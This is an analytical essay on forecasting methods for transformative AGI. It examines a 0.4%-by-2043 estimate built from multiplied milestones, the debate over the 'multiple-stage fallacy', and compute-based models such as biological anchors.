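Sanders said later that he could fairly easily be persuaded to lower the estimate for the brain. For instance, it is partly based on neurons' maximum firing rate, and they may convey less information than that rate suggests. He thought that lowering the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%; the bell curve gives 10 to 22. The final estimate would rise to between 0.6% and 0.9%. Even centring the curve on 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would make an AGI affordable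 on 2023 hardware, would give 83% for this milestone and 2.1% overall if the other numbers stayed the same.

The hardware forecast assumes that AI will still run on silicon transistors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a new computing technology less than a 1% chance of running AI on a global scale by 2043. Sanders thought even a superhuman AGI would need 15 years or more to move the world off semiconductor transistors, though he added this depends on how superhuman it is.

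### Robots, chips and power

Sanders did not think that the robots of 2023 could do most human jobs, even with a human-level AGI controlling them. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have many sensors. He cited the rarity of remote-controlled robots as evidence. Plenty of people around the world would operate one for a dollar an hour, so if the robots were good enough, companies could already be using them with human operators. This argument supports his claim about existing robots, but the 60% is a judgement about how much robots will improve in twenty years, and the argument gives little guidance on that.

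The 46% for chips and power comes from a table in which each row is a possible number of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each number a probability and then estimated the chances that industry could make that many wafers and generate the power to run the chips.

An invented example shows how such a number might come about. Suppose one chip can do the work of one person, and a billion workers are to be replaced. A wafer yields around 60 large AI chips, so a billion chips would take about 17 million wafers. This is roughly what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could produce in 2023 if it used all its factories, including those that make much simpler chips. At 700 watts each, the billion chips would use about a fifth of the world's electricity. If replacing each worker took ten chips, replacing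 all of them would take ten years of TSMC's capacity and twice the world's electricity.

The number of chips AGI needs determines how hard it is to make enough wafers and to generate enough power, so it is important to estimate the two together. Over the whole table, the chance of enough wafers is 51% and the chance of enough power is 57%. Working row by row, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got 46% for both together, so the chance of enough power given enough wafers is about 90%. It is this high because the cases where industry can make enough wafers are mostly ones where AGI needs few of them, and in those cases power is rarely a problem. Multiplying 51% by 57% would have given 29% and lowered the final estimate from 0.40% to 0.25%.

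### Derailment

The last five factors cover events that could delay transformative AGI past 2043. Each is the probability that one kind of event doesn't cause such a delay in a world that would otherwise have met the deadline. Multiplied together, they come to 38%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought such a world would more likely than not miss the deadline.

In their estimate, a war or depression could derail AGI by delaying it a few years, without making it impossible, because most of the scenarios that meet the earlier milestones do so shortly before 2043. The 95% chance of avoiding derailment by a depression combines the chance of a depression with the chance that it causes such a delay. They estimated a 0.5% chance of a severe depression each year, or about 10% over twenty years, so a 5% chance of derailment implies that about half of such depressions would push AGI past the deadline.

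They gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 30% chance that war would derail progress toward AGI. Much of their concern was about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, since TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips. If its factories stopped, the chip designer Nvidia would have to compete for capacity at Samsung, adapt its designs to Samsung's process, have new production masks made and wait for output to become reliable. Replacing all the lost capacity would also require new factories. Sanders expected this to take a handful of years.

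Several of these numbers depend on the world being close to AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought proximity to AGI would make restrictive regulation and war more likely, reduce the risk from natural pandemics, and increase the risk from engineered ones.

They also estimated the probability of each derailment assuming that the others do not happen, and regarded wars, pandemics and depressions as fairly independent over the past century. A critic could reply that the First World War contributed to the Great Depression, which contributed to the Second World War. If disasters cluster, the chance of escaping all of them is higher, but the effect on the total is limited. In the extreme case, regulation and war would always derail the same worlds, and the other three derailments would happen only in those worlds. The chance of escaping all five would then be 70% instead of 38%, and the total would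 be 0.74%.

A more serious problem is that all five factors can only reduce the total. A great-power war might speed up AI if governments spent heavily on it. Sanders acknowledged that he and Allyn-Feuer had not set aside any probability for upheavals that speed up AI, and that doing so would give much higher numbers. Before derailment, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is 1.1%, so an upheaval could in principle bring it about in the other 99% or so of worlds. If that happened in only one in a hundred of them, the total would rise from 0.4% to 1.4%.

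### Recomputing the total

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.3996%, so the 0.4% is arithmetically correct. The next table shows each factor's contribution to the reduction from 100%, on a logarithmic scale, and what the product would be if that factor were certain.

| Factor | Probability | Share of the reduction | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 16% | 33% | 2.5% |
| Learning | 40% | 17% | 1.0% |
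| Chips and power | 46% | 14% | 0.87% |
| Algorithms | 60% | 9% | 0.67% |
| Robots | 60% | 9% | 0.67% |
| Regulation | 70% | 6% | 0.57% |
| War | 70% | 6% | 0.57% |
| AI-caused delay | 90% | 2% | 0.44% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 2% | 0.44% |
| Depressions | 95% | 1% | 0.42% |

A logarithmic scale is appropriate because the factors multiply. The ten together divide the probability by 250, and the running cost alone divides it by 6.25. Dividing by 6.25 three times has almost the same effect as all ten factors, so the running cost accounts for about a third of the reduction. The five derailment factors together account for only 18%, and removing them all raises the total to 1.1%. Pandemics, depressions and AI-caused delay have very little effect. Most of the time spent checking the estimate should therefore go to the brain's computation and the price of hardware.

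Some of the gap between 0.4% and the 10% to 45% that Open Philanthropy reported for its judges could come from the definition of AGI. Suppose AGI must learn faster than people but may cost any amount to run, and need not have a body or exist in large numbers. Removing the factors for running cost, robots, and chips and power leaves 60% × 40% × 38%, or 9%, just below the judges' range. Removing the requirement for fast learning as well gives 23%, well inside that range. These figures are rough because the chance of derailment would be different for an easier target. The judges were also answering a question that specified human cost or less, and may have had that requirement firmly in mind. Still, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were not pessimistic about AI software, since they gave the necessary algorithms a 60% chance of existing by 2043, higher than the probability any judge gave AGI.

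### How hard it is to reach 10%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that a total above 10% requires probabilities that "feel unreasonably high", and that even 3% seems unlikely. They conceded that high totals are difficult to reach "by construction" but considered the framework fair.

To illustrate the point, they gave three more optimistic sets of probabilities, which multiply to about 4.4%, 7.2% and 14%. The first two support the claim, but the third is above 10% and within the range of the judges' answers. The framework can therefore produce an estimate that high, although it takes large changes to the probabilities.

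One way to measure how large the changes must be is to multiply the odds of every factor by the same amount. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. Doubling the odds turns 60% into 75%, 16% into 28% and 90% into 95%. Doubling the odds of all ten factors raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 3.3%. Tripling them raises it to 8.2%, and quadrupling them raises it to 14%.

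Quadrupling the odds raises the probabilities to 86% for the algorithms, 73% for learning and 43% for the running cost. Whether these are unreasonable depends on the reader's view of each subject, and someone who expected rapid progress in AI in 2023 could reasonably have believed all three. But they would have had to be more optimistic than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about nearly everything. Even certainty about a single factor would raise the total to no more than 2.5%, compared with 10.4% for certainty about the algorithms, learning and running cost together.

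### What correlation could change

Even if the ten numbers were unconditional, the total could not exceed 16%, and it would reach 16% only if every other milestone were met whenever AGI is cheap to run. Applying that assumption only to the five technical milestones, and leaving the derailment factors unchanged, gives 6.0%.

Each probability is meant to be conditional on the earlier milestones being met. Anyone who accepts 60%, 40% and 16% on those terms has to accept an overall probability of at most 3.8%, whatever they think about robots, factories or wars. A critic who objects that the milestones are correlated therefore also has to show that a particular number is too low given that the earlier milestones have been met.

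This objection is weak against the 46% for chips and power, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set it well above their unconditional figure and explicitly linked wafers to electricity. It is stronger against the 16%, which is conditional on people having already invented algorithms that can learn nearly any task with a realistic amount of computing power. That condition makes the upper end of the range for an AGI's computing needs implausible. An AGI that needed 10²⁴ operations a second would cost about $25 million an hour to run in 2043, even after the expected improvement in hardware, and it is hard to see how anyone could have developed and tested it.

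The bell curve gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose the existence of the algorithms rules out any AGI needing more than 10²² operations a second, which would cost $250,000 an hour. The curve puts 32% of its probability above that point. Removing this part and rescaling the rest raises the chance of a running cost below $25 an hour from 21% to 31%, and the total from 0.5% to 0.8%. No correction is needed if the original range already reflected the earlier milestones, but the fact that it extends to 10²⁵ suggests it reflected them only in part.

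A correction of this size would raise the estimate from 0.4% to about 0.8%, which is still not close to the judges' figures. To get close through conditioning alone, a critic would have to find similar errors in most of the large factors, or one much larger error.

### The same framework for 2100

On their own, the changes already described to the factors for learning, chips and power, and war would bring the total to only 2.8%, a small part of the 41% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got for 2100.

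Most of the remaining increase has to come from a higher probability that running an AGI costs less than $25. If that probability had stayed at 16%, the total could not have passed 14%, even with certainty about algorithms, robots, regulation, pandemics and everything else. A total of 41% requires it to be at least 46%. Over such a long period, hardware can improve much further, and engineers have decades to make a working AGI more efficient.

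On these numbers, if transformative AGI arrives this century, the chance that it arrives by 2043 is only about 1%. The average chance per year is about 0.02% before 2043 and 0.9% from then until 2100, more than forty times as high. Sanders explained the increase with an S-shaped curve, in which success is very unlikely at first, much more likely in the middle decades, and less likely again if it still has not come, because the delay would suggest that something important was missing.

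Sanders guessed, without much thought, that the figure for 2053 might be 3%, about 7.5 times the figure for 2043. Five hard steps would produce almost the same increase under Carter's rule, since extending the window from 20 years to 30 multiplies their chance by 1.5⁵, or 7.6. Sanders did not derive his guess from that rule, and the agreement may be a coincidence, but it gives a sense of how sensitive the estimate is to the deadline. By the same rule, a 15-year window would have cut the 0.4% to about 0.1%.

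## The argument over whether the method is biased

When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders posted their estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, several commenters objected to the method as well as the numbers. They suspected that multiplying many probabilities nearly always gives too low an estimate, and they cited an argument Yudkowsky posted on Facebook in 2016.

### Yudkowsky's case against multiplying stages

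His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed "six stages of doom" that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying the six chances gives 1 in 64, or 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

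By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver had given him a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, which implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky took the market price to mean roughly a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference mainly to a failure to condition each probability on Trump having succeeded at the earlier stages. He thought Silver had probably pictured the weak candidate of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring. The later probabilities should have been about a Trump who had already won the early contests, and who was therefore a stronger candidate than Silver's model allowed for. Yudkowsky added that knowing to condition is not enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when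 they live through one.

He also blamed the habit of giving middling probabilities. People who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to it because they have learned to distrust anyone who claims to be 90% sure. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to exploit the habit by adding stages. The remaining error on his list is leaving out disjunctive paths, though he did not think it had mattered much in Silver's case.

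The example supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. Replacing Silver's 50% estimates for the last two stages with the market's combined 74% raises the original forecast only from 1.6% to 4.6%, because the first four stages still multiply to 1 in 16. The total would have reached 10% only if those four had averaged 61%. Traders in March 2016 also knew how many delegates Trump had and who was still running against him, not just that he had passed four stages. A forecaster in 2015 had to average over every way he could have got that far, including narrowly, so the right conditional probability may have been lower than 74%. Yudkowsky himself allowed that a low starting probability might not have been crazy.

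Silver published an account of the mistake in May 2016. He thought most of the problem may have been that he had no statistical model, since his early odds were educated guesses. He also warned that a single nomination is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate.

Yudkowsky's second example, which he considered much worse, was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every probability on the earlier steps, that he had left out other routes because one was far likelier than the rest, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the approach a fallacy. A commenter explained why conditioning might have failed anyway. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason,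 such as cryonics having become a large, successful industry, that also made the later steps likelier. With about thirty probabilities on the list, nobody could search for every such reason and adjust every number to match.

### Conditioning in the 2023 paper

In their paper, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the charge of bias. They asked whether they had used unconditional probabilities or overlooked parallel routes, and declared themselves "innocent of both sins". As evidence, they cited the factors they had adjusted, such as the one for chip and power production. The commenters looked for factors that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had not adjusted enough.

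One commenter objected that the estimate of a 0.5% chance of a depression per year looked like an ordinary historical rate, although it was supposed to describe a world on course for transformative AGI. In a world where AI had already automated a fifth of the work of 2022, he expected severe depressions to be much rarer. He also doubted that one would do much damage to AI, since past financial crises had no visible effect on research output, the size of AI models or the strength of chess programs. He thought perhaps one crisis in ten would derail AGI, where the paper implied about one in two. He may well be right, but the correction barely changes the total. With a 10% chance of a depression and a one in ten chance that it derails AGI, the factor rises from 95% to 99% and the total from 0.40% to 0.42%.

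The same commenter thought the 46% for chips and power too low for a world that already had cheap AGI and capable robots to help build the factories. Sanders answered that if an early AGI needs an enormous amount of computation, the factories have to exist before it does, so it cannot help to build them. He said the forecaster can assume help only from its predecessors, such as better specialised AI or a human-level system that is very expensive to run. The commenter replied that a world on course for AGI by 2043 should have very capable predecessors by 2030 or 2035. Sanders agreed, but did not expect them to speed things up dramatically. He pointed out that companies could hire millions of clever people to work on AI and do not, which suggested to him that the supply of clever people was not the main constraint.

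Sanders conceded more about war. Another commenter noted that an earlier milestone assumes a massive expansion of chip production, after which an invasion of Taiwan would probably matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said that he and Allyn-Feuer might have anchored too much on where factories stood in 2023.

If the commenters are right on all three points, and the factors become 99% for depressions, 85% for war, and 80% for chips and power, the total rises to 0.88%. To get a much higher total, a critic has to challenge the other technical factors, as the commenter who raised the point about Taiwan did. He saw better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computation and better control of robots as parts of one trend, so a world that has the algorithms should have a good chance of achieving the rest. If the algorithms stay at 60% and each of the other four technical milestones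 gets 80%, the total is 9.3%, close to the lowest probability given by any of the contest's judges.

Those numbers are only an illustration. Someone who prefers 80% for learning and running cost needs a reason to think that good algorithms lead to fast learning and low running costs.

### Missing routes and one-sided factors

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the charge that their list missed some routes to AGI by saying that its steps were generic. Commenters replied that some of the steps were still unnecessary. The clearest case is the requirement that AGI learn faster than people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that a person can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, and that the window was twenty years long. He also thought that running many copies in parallel would greatly shorten the time needed. Sanders agreed that slow learning would be an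 obstacle only if the algorithms arrived late in the window.

Transformative AGI could therefore arrive by 2043 without meeting one of the listed milestones, if the algorithms come early and the systems then learn at a human pace. If this happens in a quarter of the cases where nobody finds a faster way to learn, the factor should be 40% + 60% × ¼, or 55%, and the total rises to 0.55%. If the 40% already allowed for early arrival, no correction is needed, but the milestone then means "AGI learns fast enough for the time remaining", which is different from the one listed.

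Sanders invited sceptical readers to set a doubtful milestone to 100%, which suits only readers who are certain that it won't be an obstacle. A reader who is unsure whether a step is needed must work out an intermediate figure like the 55%, and the wording of the milestone doesn't make this clear.

A related problem is that the derailment factors can only lower the total. One commenter had suggested that a war could make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. When Sanders asked for a number, the commenter guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had about a 20% chance of having that effect. He put the chance higher if the war began before 2030, and close to zero if it began in 2041.

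The commenter who had criticised the war factor proposed treating both directions alike by pairing derailment with "rerailment", an upheaval that puts AGI back on schedule in a world that would otherwise have missed the deadline. His three examples were an international race like the one for nuclear weapons, a superintelligent but expensive AI that supplies key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule, at least one does so about 14% of the time. Nearly all worlds are initially off schedule in the paper's framework, so the total probability of AGI by the deadline is also about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is 3.3%.

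Sanders had conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer left such upheavals out. But the two directions are not symmetric, as the commenter recognized. On the paper's numbers, a world on schedule is usually only just on schedule, so a delay of two or three years is enough to make it miss the date, while a world off schedule may be decades behind. An upheaval of a given size will therefore derail more easily than it rerails, and 5% may be much too high. Even so, the omission matters more than any of the five derailment factors, which together change the total by less than a factor of three.

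### Middling probabilities

The 2023 paper shows some signs of the reluctance that Yudkowsky described. Four of its five technical factors lie between 40% and 60%, and together they divide the total by 15, about half of the whole reduction on a logarithmic scale. Sanders himself said that the small product came from being unsure about each component, and that people who expected AGI by 2043 were the ones taking a confident position.

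In a debate under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter worried far more about people being overconfident in flimsy models than about their being underconfident. Others replied that multiplying stages can turn underconfidence into overconfidence. A forecaster who is too unsure about each of ten steps ends up too sure that AGI won't arrive by the date, because a 0.4% chance that it will is also a 99.6% chance that it won't.

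A pull towards 50% can also raise the total, because it lowers probabilities that should be above 50% but raises those that should be below. Suppose Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had moved every number a tenth of the way towards 50%, the same small bias that reduced a true 50% to 31% when a forecaster split it into ten parts. Correcting this would raise 60% to 61% and 90% to 94%, but lower 40% to 39% and 16% to 12%. The total would fall from 0.40% to 0.38%.

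This bias alone therefore cannot explain the low estimate. It seriously distorts the estimate when an event is likely, because every stage must then have a probability close to 100% and every correction goes in the same direction. Critics who blame it for the 0.4% assume that stage probabilities such as 40% and 16% should have been well above 50%, which needs separate support.

### Compensation

Christiano made an objection that would hold even if every conditional probability on a list were correct. He compared the 2023 estimate to a calculation about five quantities that each follow a bell curve. Their sum is above its average half the time, but the chance that all five are above their own averages is only (½)⁵, or 1 in 32. Requiring all five to be above average excludes every case in which a large surplus in one quantity makes up for a small shortfall in another.

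This kind of compensation is common in AI. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for the same work, and cheaper chips can make up for inefficient algorithms. Christiano guessed that 2013 methods could do more or less anything that 2023 methods could, given much more computation and some fiddling. He also thought that very capable AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies, whereas weak AI would need bodies far better than a human's. If so, how good the robots must be depends on how good the AI is.

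Suppose, for example, that AGI requires the effective computation available to AI developers to grow by five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. Algorithms, hardware and spending are each expected to supply two orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of one, and the three are independent. Their sum then has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73, so the probability that it reaches 5 is 72%.

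A forecaster who turns this into three milestones might require each source to supply a third of the total, or 1.67 orders of magnitude. Each source has a 63% chance of doing so, and 0.63³ is 25%. This estimate leaves out the 47% chance that at least one source falls short but the others make up for it.

| Orders of magnitude required | Chance that the sum is enough | Chance that each source supplies its third | Ratio |
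|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 25% | 2.9 |
| 6 | 50% | 12.5% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 28% | 5.0% | 5.6 |
| 9 | 4.2% | 0.4% | 10 |

The proportional error grows as the target gets harder and as the number of sources increases. With ten sources and the same required average of 1.67 from each, the total meets the target 85% of the time, but all ten supply at least 1.67 only 1% of the time.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer did not believe anything like the bell-curve calculation. He said they had multiplied conditional probabilities and had raised several of them considerably for that reason. Christiano answered that conditioning doesn't help, and the worked case supports him. The three sources are independent, so 63% is already the correct conditional probability for each. The chain rule then gives the exact probability that all three supply their third, but that is the wrong event, because a surplus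 from one source can cover a shortfall in another. Correlation would shrink the error. If the sources always rose and fell together, none could make up for another, and both methods would give 63%.

Sanders gave a better answer elsewhere in the exchange. The estimate for chips and power covers a wide range of computing needs, so efficient algorithms do reduce the number of factories required. Likewise, the grid for running cost lets cheap hardware offset the needs of an AGI that uses a lot of computation. Christiano accepted part of this and added a note to his comment calling one of his criticisms unfair, because the paper did consider AI far more efficient than the brain and relied heavily on that possibility.

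Two of the ten factors therefore allow for compensation internally. Between factors, compensation depends on how the forecaster words each milestone. "Enough chips for whatever AGI turns out to need" adjusts to the earlier results, so no compensation is lost. But "A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans" is a fixed requirement, so the product leaves out every scenario that fails to meet it but has years to spare.

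Christiano objected to the derailment factors, arguing that a war or a shortage only makes AGI harder, so a forecaster should add up the delays and see whether the total is too long. Sanders replied that the 70% figure already allowed for wars that would not push AGI past 2043, which answers the charge that the paper treats every war as ruling out AGI by then. But whether a three-year delay makes AGI too late depends on how much time is left, and Sanders agreed that derailment would be much less likely if AGI proved easy and came early. A single figure of 70% has to average over those cases. Adding up delays could also help the paper's case, since two delays that would each leave enough time might together be too long.

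Christiano also noticed an overlap in the evidence. Sanders had cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as a reason to expect slow learning. The paper also held that the algorithms of 2023 were inadequate and that human-level performance probably needs far more computation than cars carry. Either obstacle would be enough to explain the trouble with self-driving, so Christiano asked how it could also be evidence for a third, slow learning. Long lists risk this kind of double counting, because one disappointing technology can lower several of the probabilities being multiplied.

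Towards the end, Sanders suggested that the biggest disagreement was about how quickly AI would speed up its own development. If this happened quickly, he said, the paper's conditional probabilities would look "too low and too independent". Christiano agreed with this diagnosis but remained sceptical of the decomposition.

### The chain rule and its inputs

Some writers on forecasting think the word "fallacy" has done harm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, jokingly named a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is a theorem, so any error must come from what the forecaster puts into it. Byrnes thought Yudkowsky had found two real errors, treating optional stages as required and failing to condition. But he also thought many readers had remembered the name and forgotten the errors. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had already complained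 that the name blurs the difference between breaking an event into stages and doing it badly.

Byrnes also gave an example in which conditioning on earlier successes should lower the probability of a later one. In it, a team of AI developers overlooks a problem until it appears and then fixes it, and does this three times. If the next problem must be prevented before it ever appears, this record is discouraging, because the team has only ever reacted. Critics of conjunctive estimates usually assume that success at early stages makes success at later ones more likely. That is often true, but forecasters have to consider how the early successes were achieved.

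On LessWrong, AronT accepted that the chain rule is correct but argued that people who use it get answers that are systematically too low. He thought discussions of the fallacy made too much of missing routes and too little of correlation. In many arguments, he said, the conclusion could hardly come true without the premises, so the missing routes contain little probability. He attributed the larger error to the views behind the individual numbers.

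Someone who doubts that incentives have much power over human institutions will give lower probabilities both to companies building dangerous AI and to companies deploying it carelessly. If companies do build it, the forecaster should trust that doubt less and raise the probability of careless deployment. AronT thought people rarely do this. When they imagine an early stage succeeding, they change that one fact but keep the general outlook that made it seem unlikely.

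The problem is worse when the forecaster is arguing with someone, because each stage that succeeds against the forecaster's expectations is evidence for the rival view that predicted it. AronT compared this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated and the case about Boeing still looks sound. The trader can learn from the losses that the market prices stocks well, but not how it does so. Similarly, a forecaster can learn to defer to a rival but will find it much harder to learn to reason as the rival does.

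Silver's six stages can show how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 believed that each was a coin flip, but allowed a 10% chance that a rival view was right and each had a 90% chance. The total is

0.9 × 0.5⁶ + 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 1.4% + 5.3% = 6.7%

which is more than four times the product of six coin flips. As in the example of easy and hard worlds, each success shifts belief towards the more hopeful view. After four successes the rival view has a probability of 54%, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 55% instead of 25%. So a modest doubt about one's own outlook can contribute most of the total.

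AronT also offered some data, and rightly told readers to put almost no trust in it. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report on AI takeover who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too. This suggests people have general outlooks, which the argument requires. It doesn't show that the events are correlated, or that any particular reviewer failed to allow for a correlation.

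His claim that missing routes matter little is plausible when the listed premises are close to being part of the conclusion, but it fails badly when the list contains quantities that can make up for one another. In the worked case, which is of the second kind, two-thirds of the successful worlds miss at least one milestone.

### Choosing which outcome to break into stages

A forecaster can also make an event look too likely by listing many ways for it to happen. If ten independent routes to an event each have a true probability of 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. If the forecaster gives each route 10%, which may seem reasonable, the estimate rises to 65%. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. It added that people seldom do the calculation explicitly, and more often just say that the case for something is "disjunctive". The calculation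 about rerailment deserves the same suspicion, because three guesses of 5%, chosen for illustration, account for almost all of its 14%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, combined the two errors into a single criticism of Carlsmith's report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he observed that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, about 5%, lay between these figures. Soares feared that the number of stages had shaped the estimate more than the evidence had.

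Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of how humanity might avoid catastrophe, but this did not reassure Soares. Catastrophe still required every premise to hold, so any single failure was enough for survival. Six stages at 50% each give a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe and a 63 in 64 chance of survival. Soares argued that a real check would break survival into things that must all go right. His illustrative conditions were at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously (60%). None of these numbers looks extreme, but their product is 22.5%. That leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, about fifteen times Carlsmith's estimate.

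Soares found a small sign of the effect in his own estimates. He had put the chance of catastrophe at 77% using a three-stage version of Carlsmith's argument. When he quickly filled in the six-stage version, he got 69%, although he was on guard against the effect.

In a reply printed with Soares's comments, Carlsmith said that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. The prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack does require several unlikely events, so it is right to multiply their probabilities. The forecaster's skill is in finding the real divisions between stages, and if one hidden factor connects several stages, it should be a stage of its own. For Trump, that might have meant estimating the chance that he was a very effective campaigner, and then his chances if he was and if he wasn't. Soares agreed that some arguments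 are conjunctive and others are not, but he thought that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right.

The 2023 paper's definition of transformative AGI settles part of this question. An AI that does nearly all human work, at $25 an hour, in large numbers, needs software, bodies, chips and power, and the lack of any one could be enough to stop it. Someone who wants to treat its absence as the conjunctive outcome would have to name conditions that must all hold for it not to arrive by 2043, which is hard to do for a target that requires so much construction. For an AGI that exists only as software, the choice of which outcome to treat as conjunctive is more open. A commenter on the paper suggested asking just two questions, whether there will be very strong pressure to develop AGI and whether such an effort will succeed. He found it hard to go below 10% on either. Sanders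 put the probability of such pressure at 100%, so the forecast depends entirely on the second question, and the commenter's 10% for that is 25 times the paper's estimate. Sanders replied that the paper was an attempt to answer the second question.

The dispute was still going in 2026, when Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, had divided the path to an AI catastrophe into five stages. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, 60% that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and 20% that the AI proves unable to defeat humanity. Catastrophe requires all five safeguards to fail:

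0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier ones, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thought his case differed from Silver's because if Trump passed three stages, he was likely to pass the rest, whereas humanity would still have several chances if AI were misaligned.

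Harms replied that calling a number conditional does not make it so. He objected especially to taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general estimate that ignores the details of the case. As an example, he split the next century into years and gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, given that it had survived until then. This implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century, even though 99% sounds cautious enough for a distant year like 2093. Here the stages make catastrophe look likely, because survival is the outcome that has to pass all of them. Harms also listed routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out, such as people deliberately misusing an obedient AI (for which Bentham's Bulldog had a separate estimate of 8%) and a gradual loss of human control without a sudden attack.

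The two estimates of 70% illustrate the disagreement about conditioning. If ordinary training has failed to make superintelligent AI safe, the problem is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which should reduce the chance that better methods succeed. Lowering that chance from 70% to 40% doubles the total to 5.2%. If the same discovery also lowers the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%, the total is 7.8%, three times the original figure.

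## Forecasting models that combine requirements without multiplying them

Many objections to multiplying milestone probabilities no longer apply when a forecaster measures several requirements in a common unit, such as computation or months of progress, and estimates when the total will be large enough. A surplus in one requirement then makes up for a shortfall in another. The forecaster also gets a range of dates instead of a probability for one window.

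### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model of this kind, known as "biological anchors". Her target was AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She compared how much computation developers would need to train such an AI with how much they would have.

For the first, she took several guesses from biology and weighted them by plausibility. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and varied with the length of the tasks the AI had to learn, from seconds to years. The largest guess, 10⁴⁵ operations, was a rough count of all the computation animal brains have done during evolution. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations.

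For the second, she multiplied three projections:

effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The last term measures how much more each operation achieves as training methods improve. The probability of success by a given year is the chance that the requirement is no larger than that year's effective compute. Cotra's median was about 2050.

Her formula multiplies quantities, so adding a term does not automatically make success less likely. A forecaster could split algorithmic efficiency into ten parts without moving the date, as long as their product stays the same.

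The blogger Scott Alexander revisited the model in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He thought most of its structure had held up, because AI had improved through steady growth in effective compute, but he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. The main error was in the growth rate of effective compute. Alexander drew on a comparison by John Crox, who used data from the research organisation Epoch AI to check Cotra's model and a 2023 version by Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and chip prices were close, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%.

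Alexander put the growth the model required at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 13 years, so that one input accounts for nearly all of the error. Changing the required computation by a factor of ten moves the date by only one or two years, although critics had concentrated on the strange biological guesses behind it. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

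Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered that rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, which leave more room for improvement, and the 2012 program's task was an easy one.

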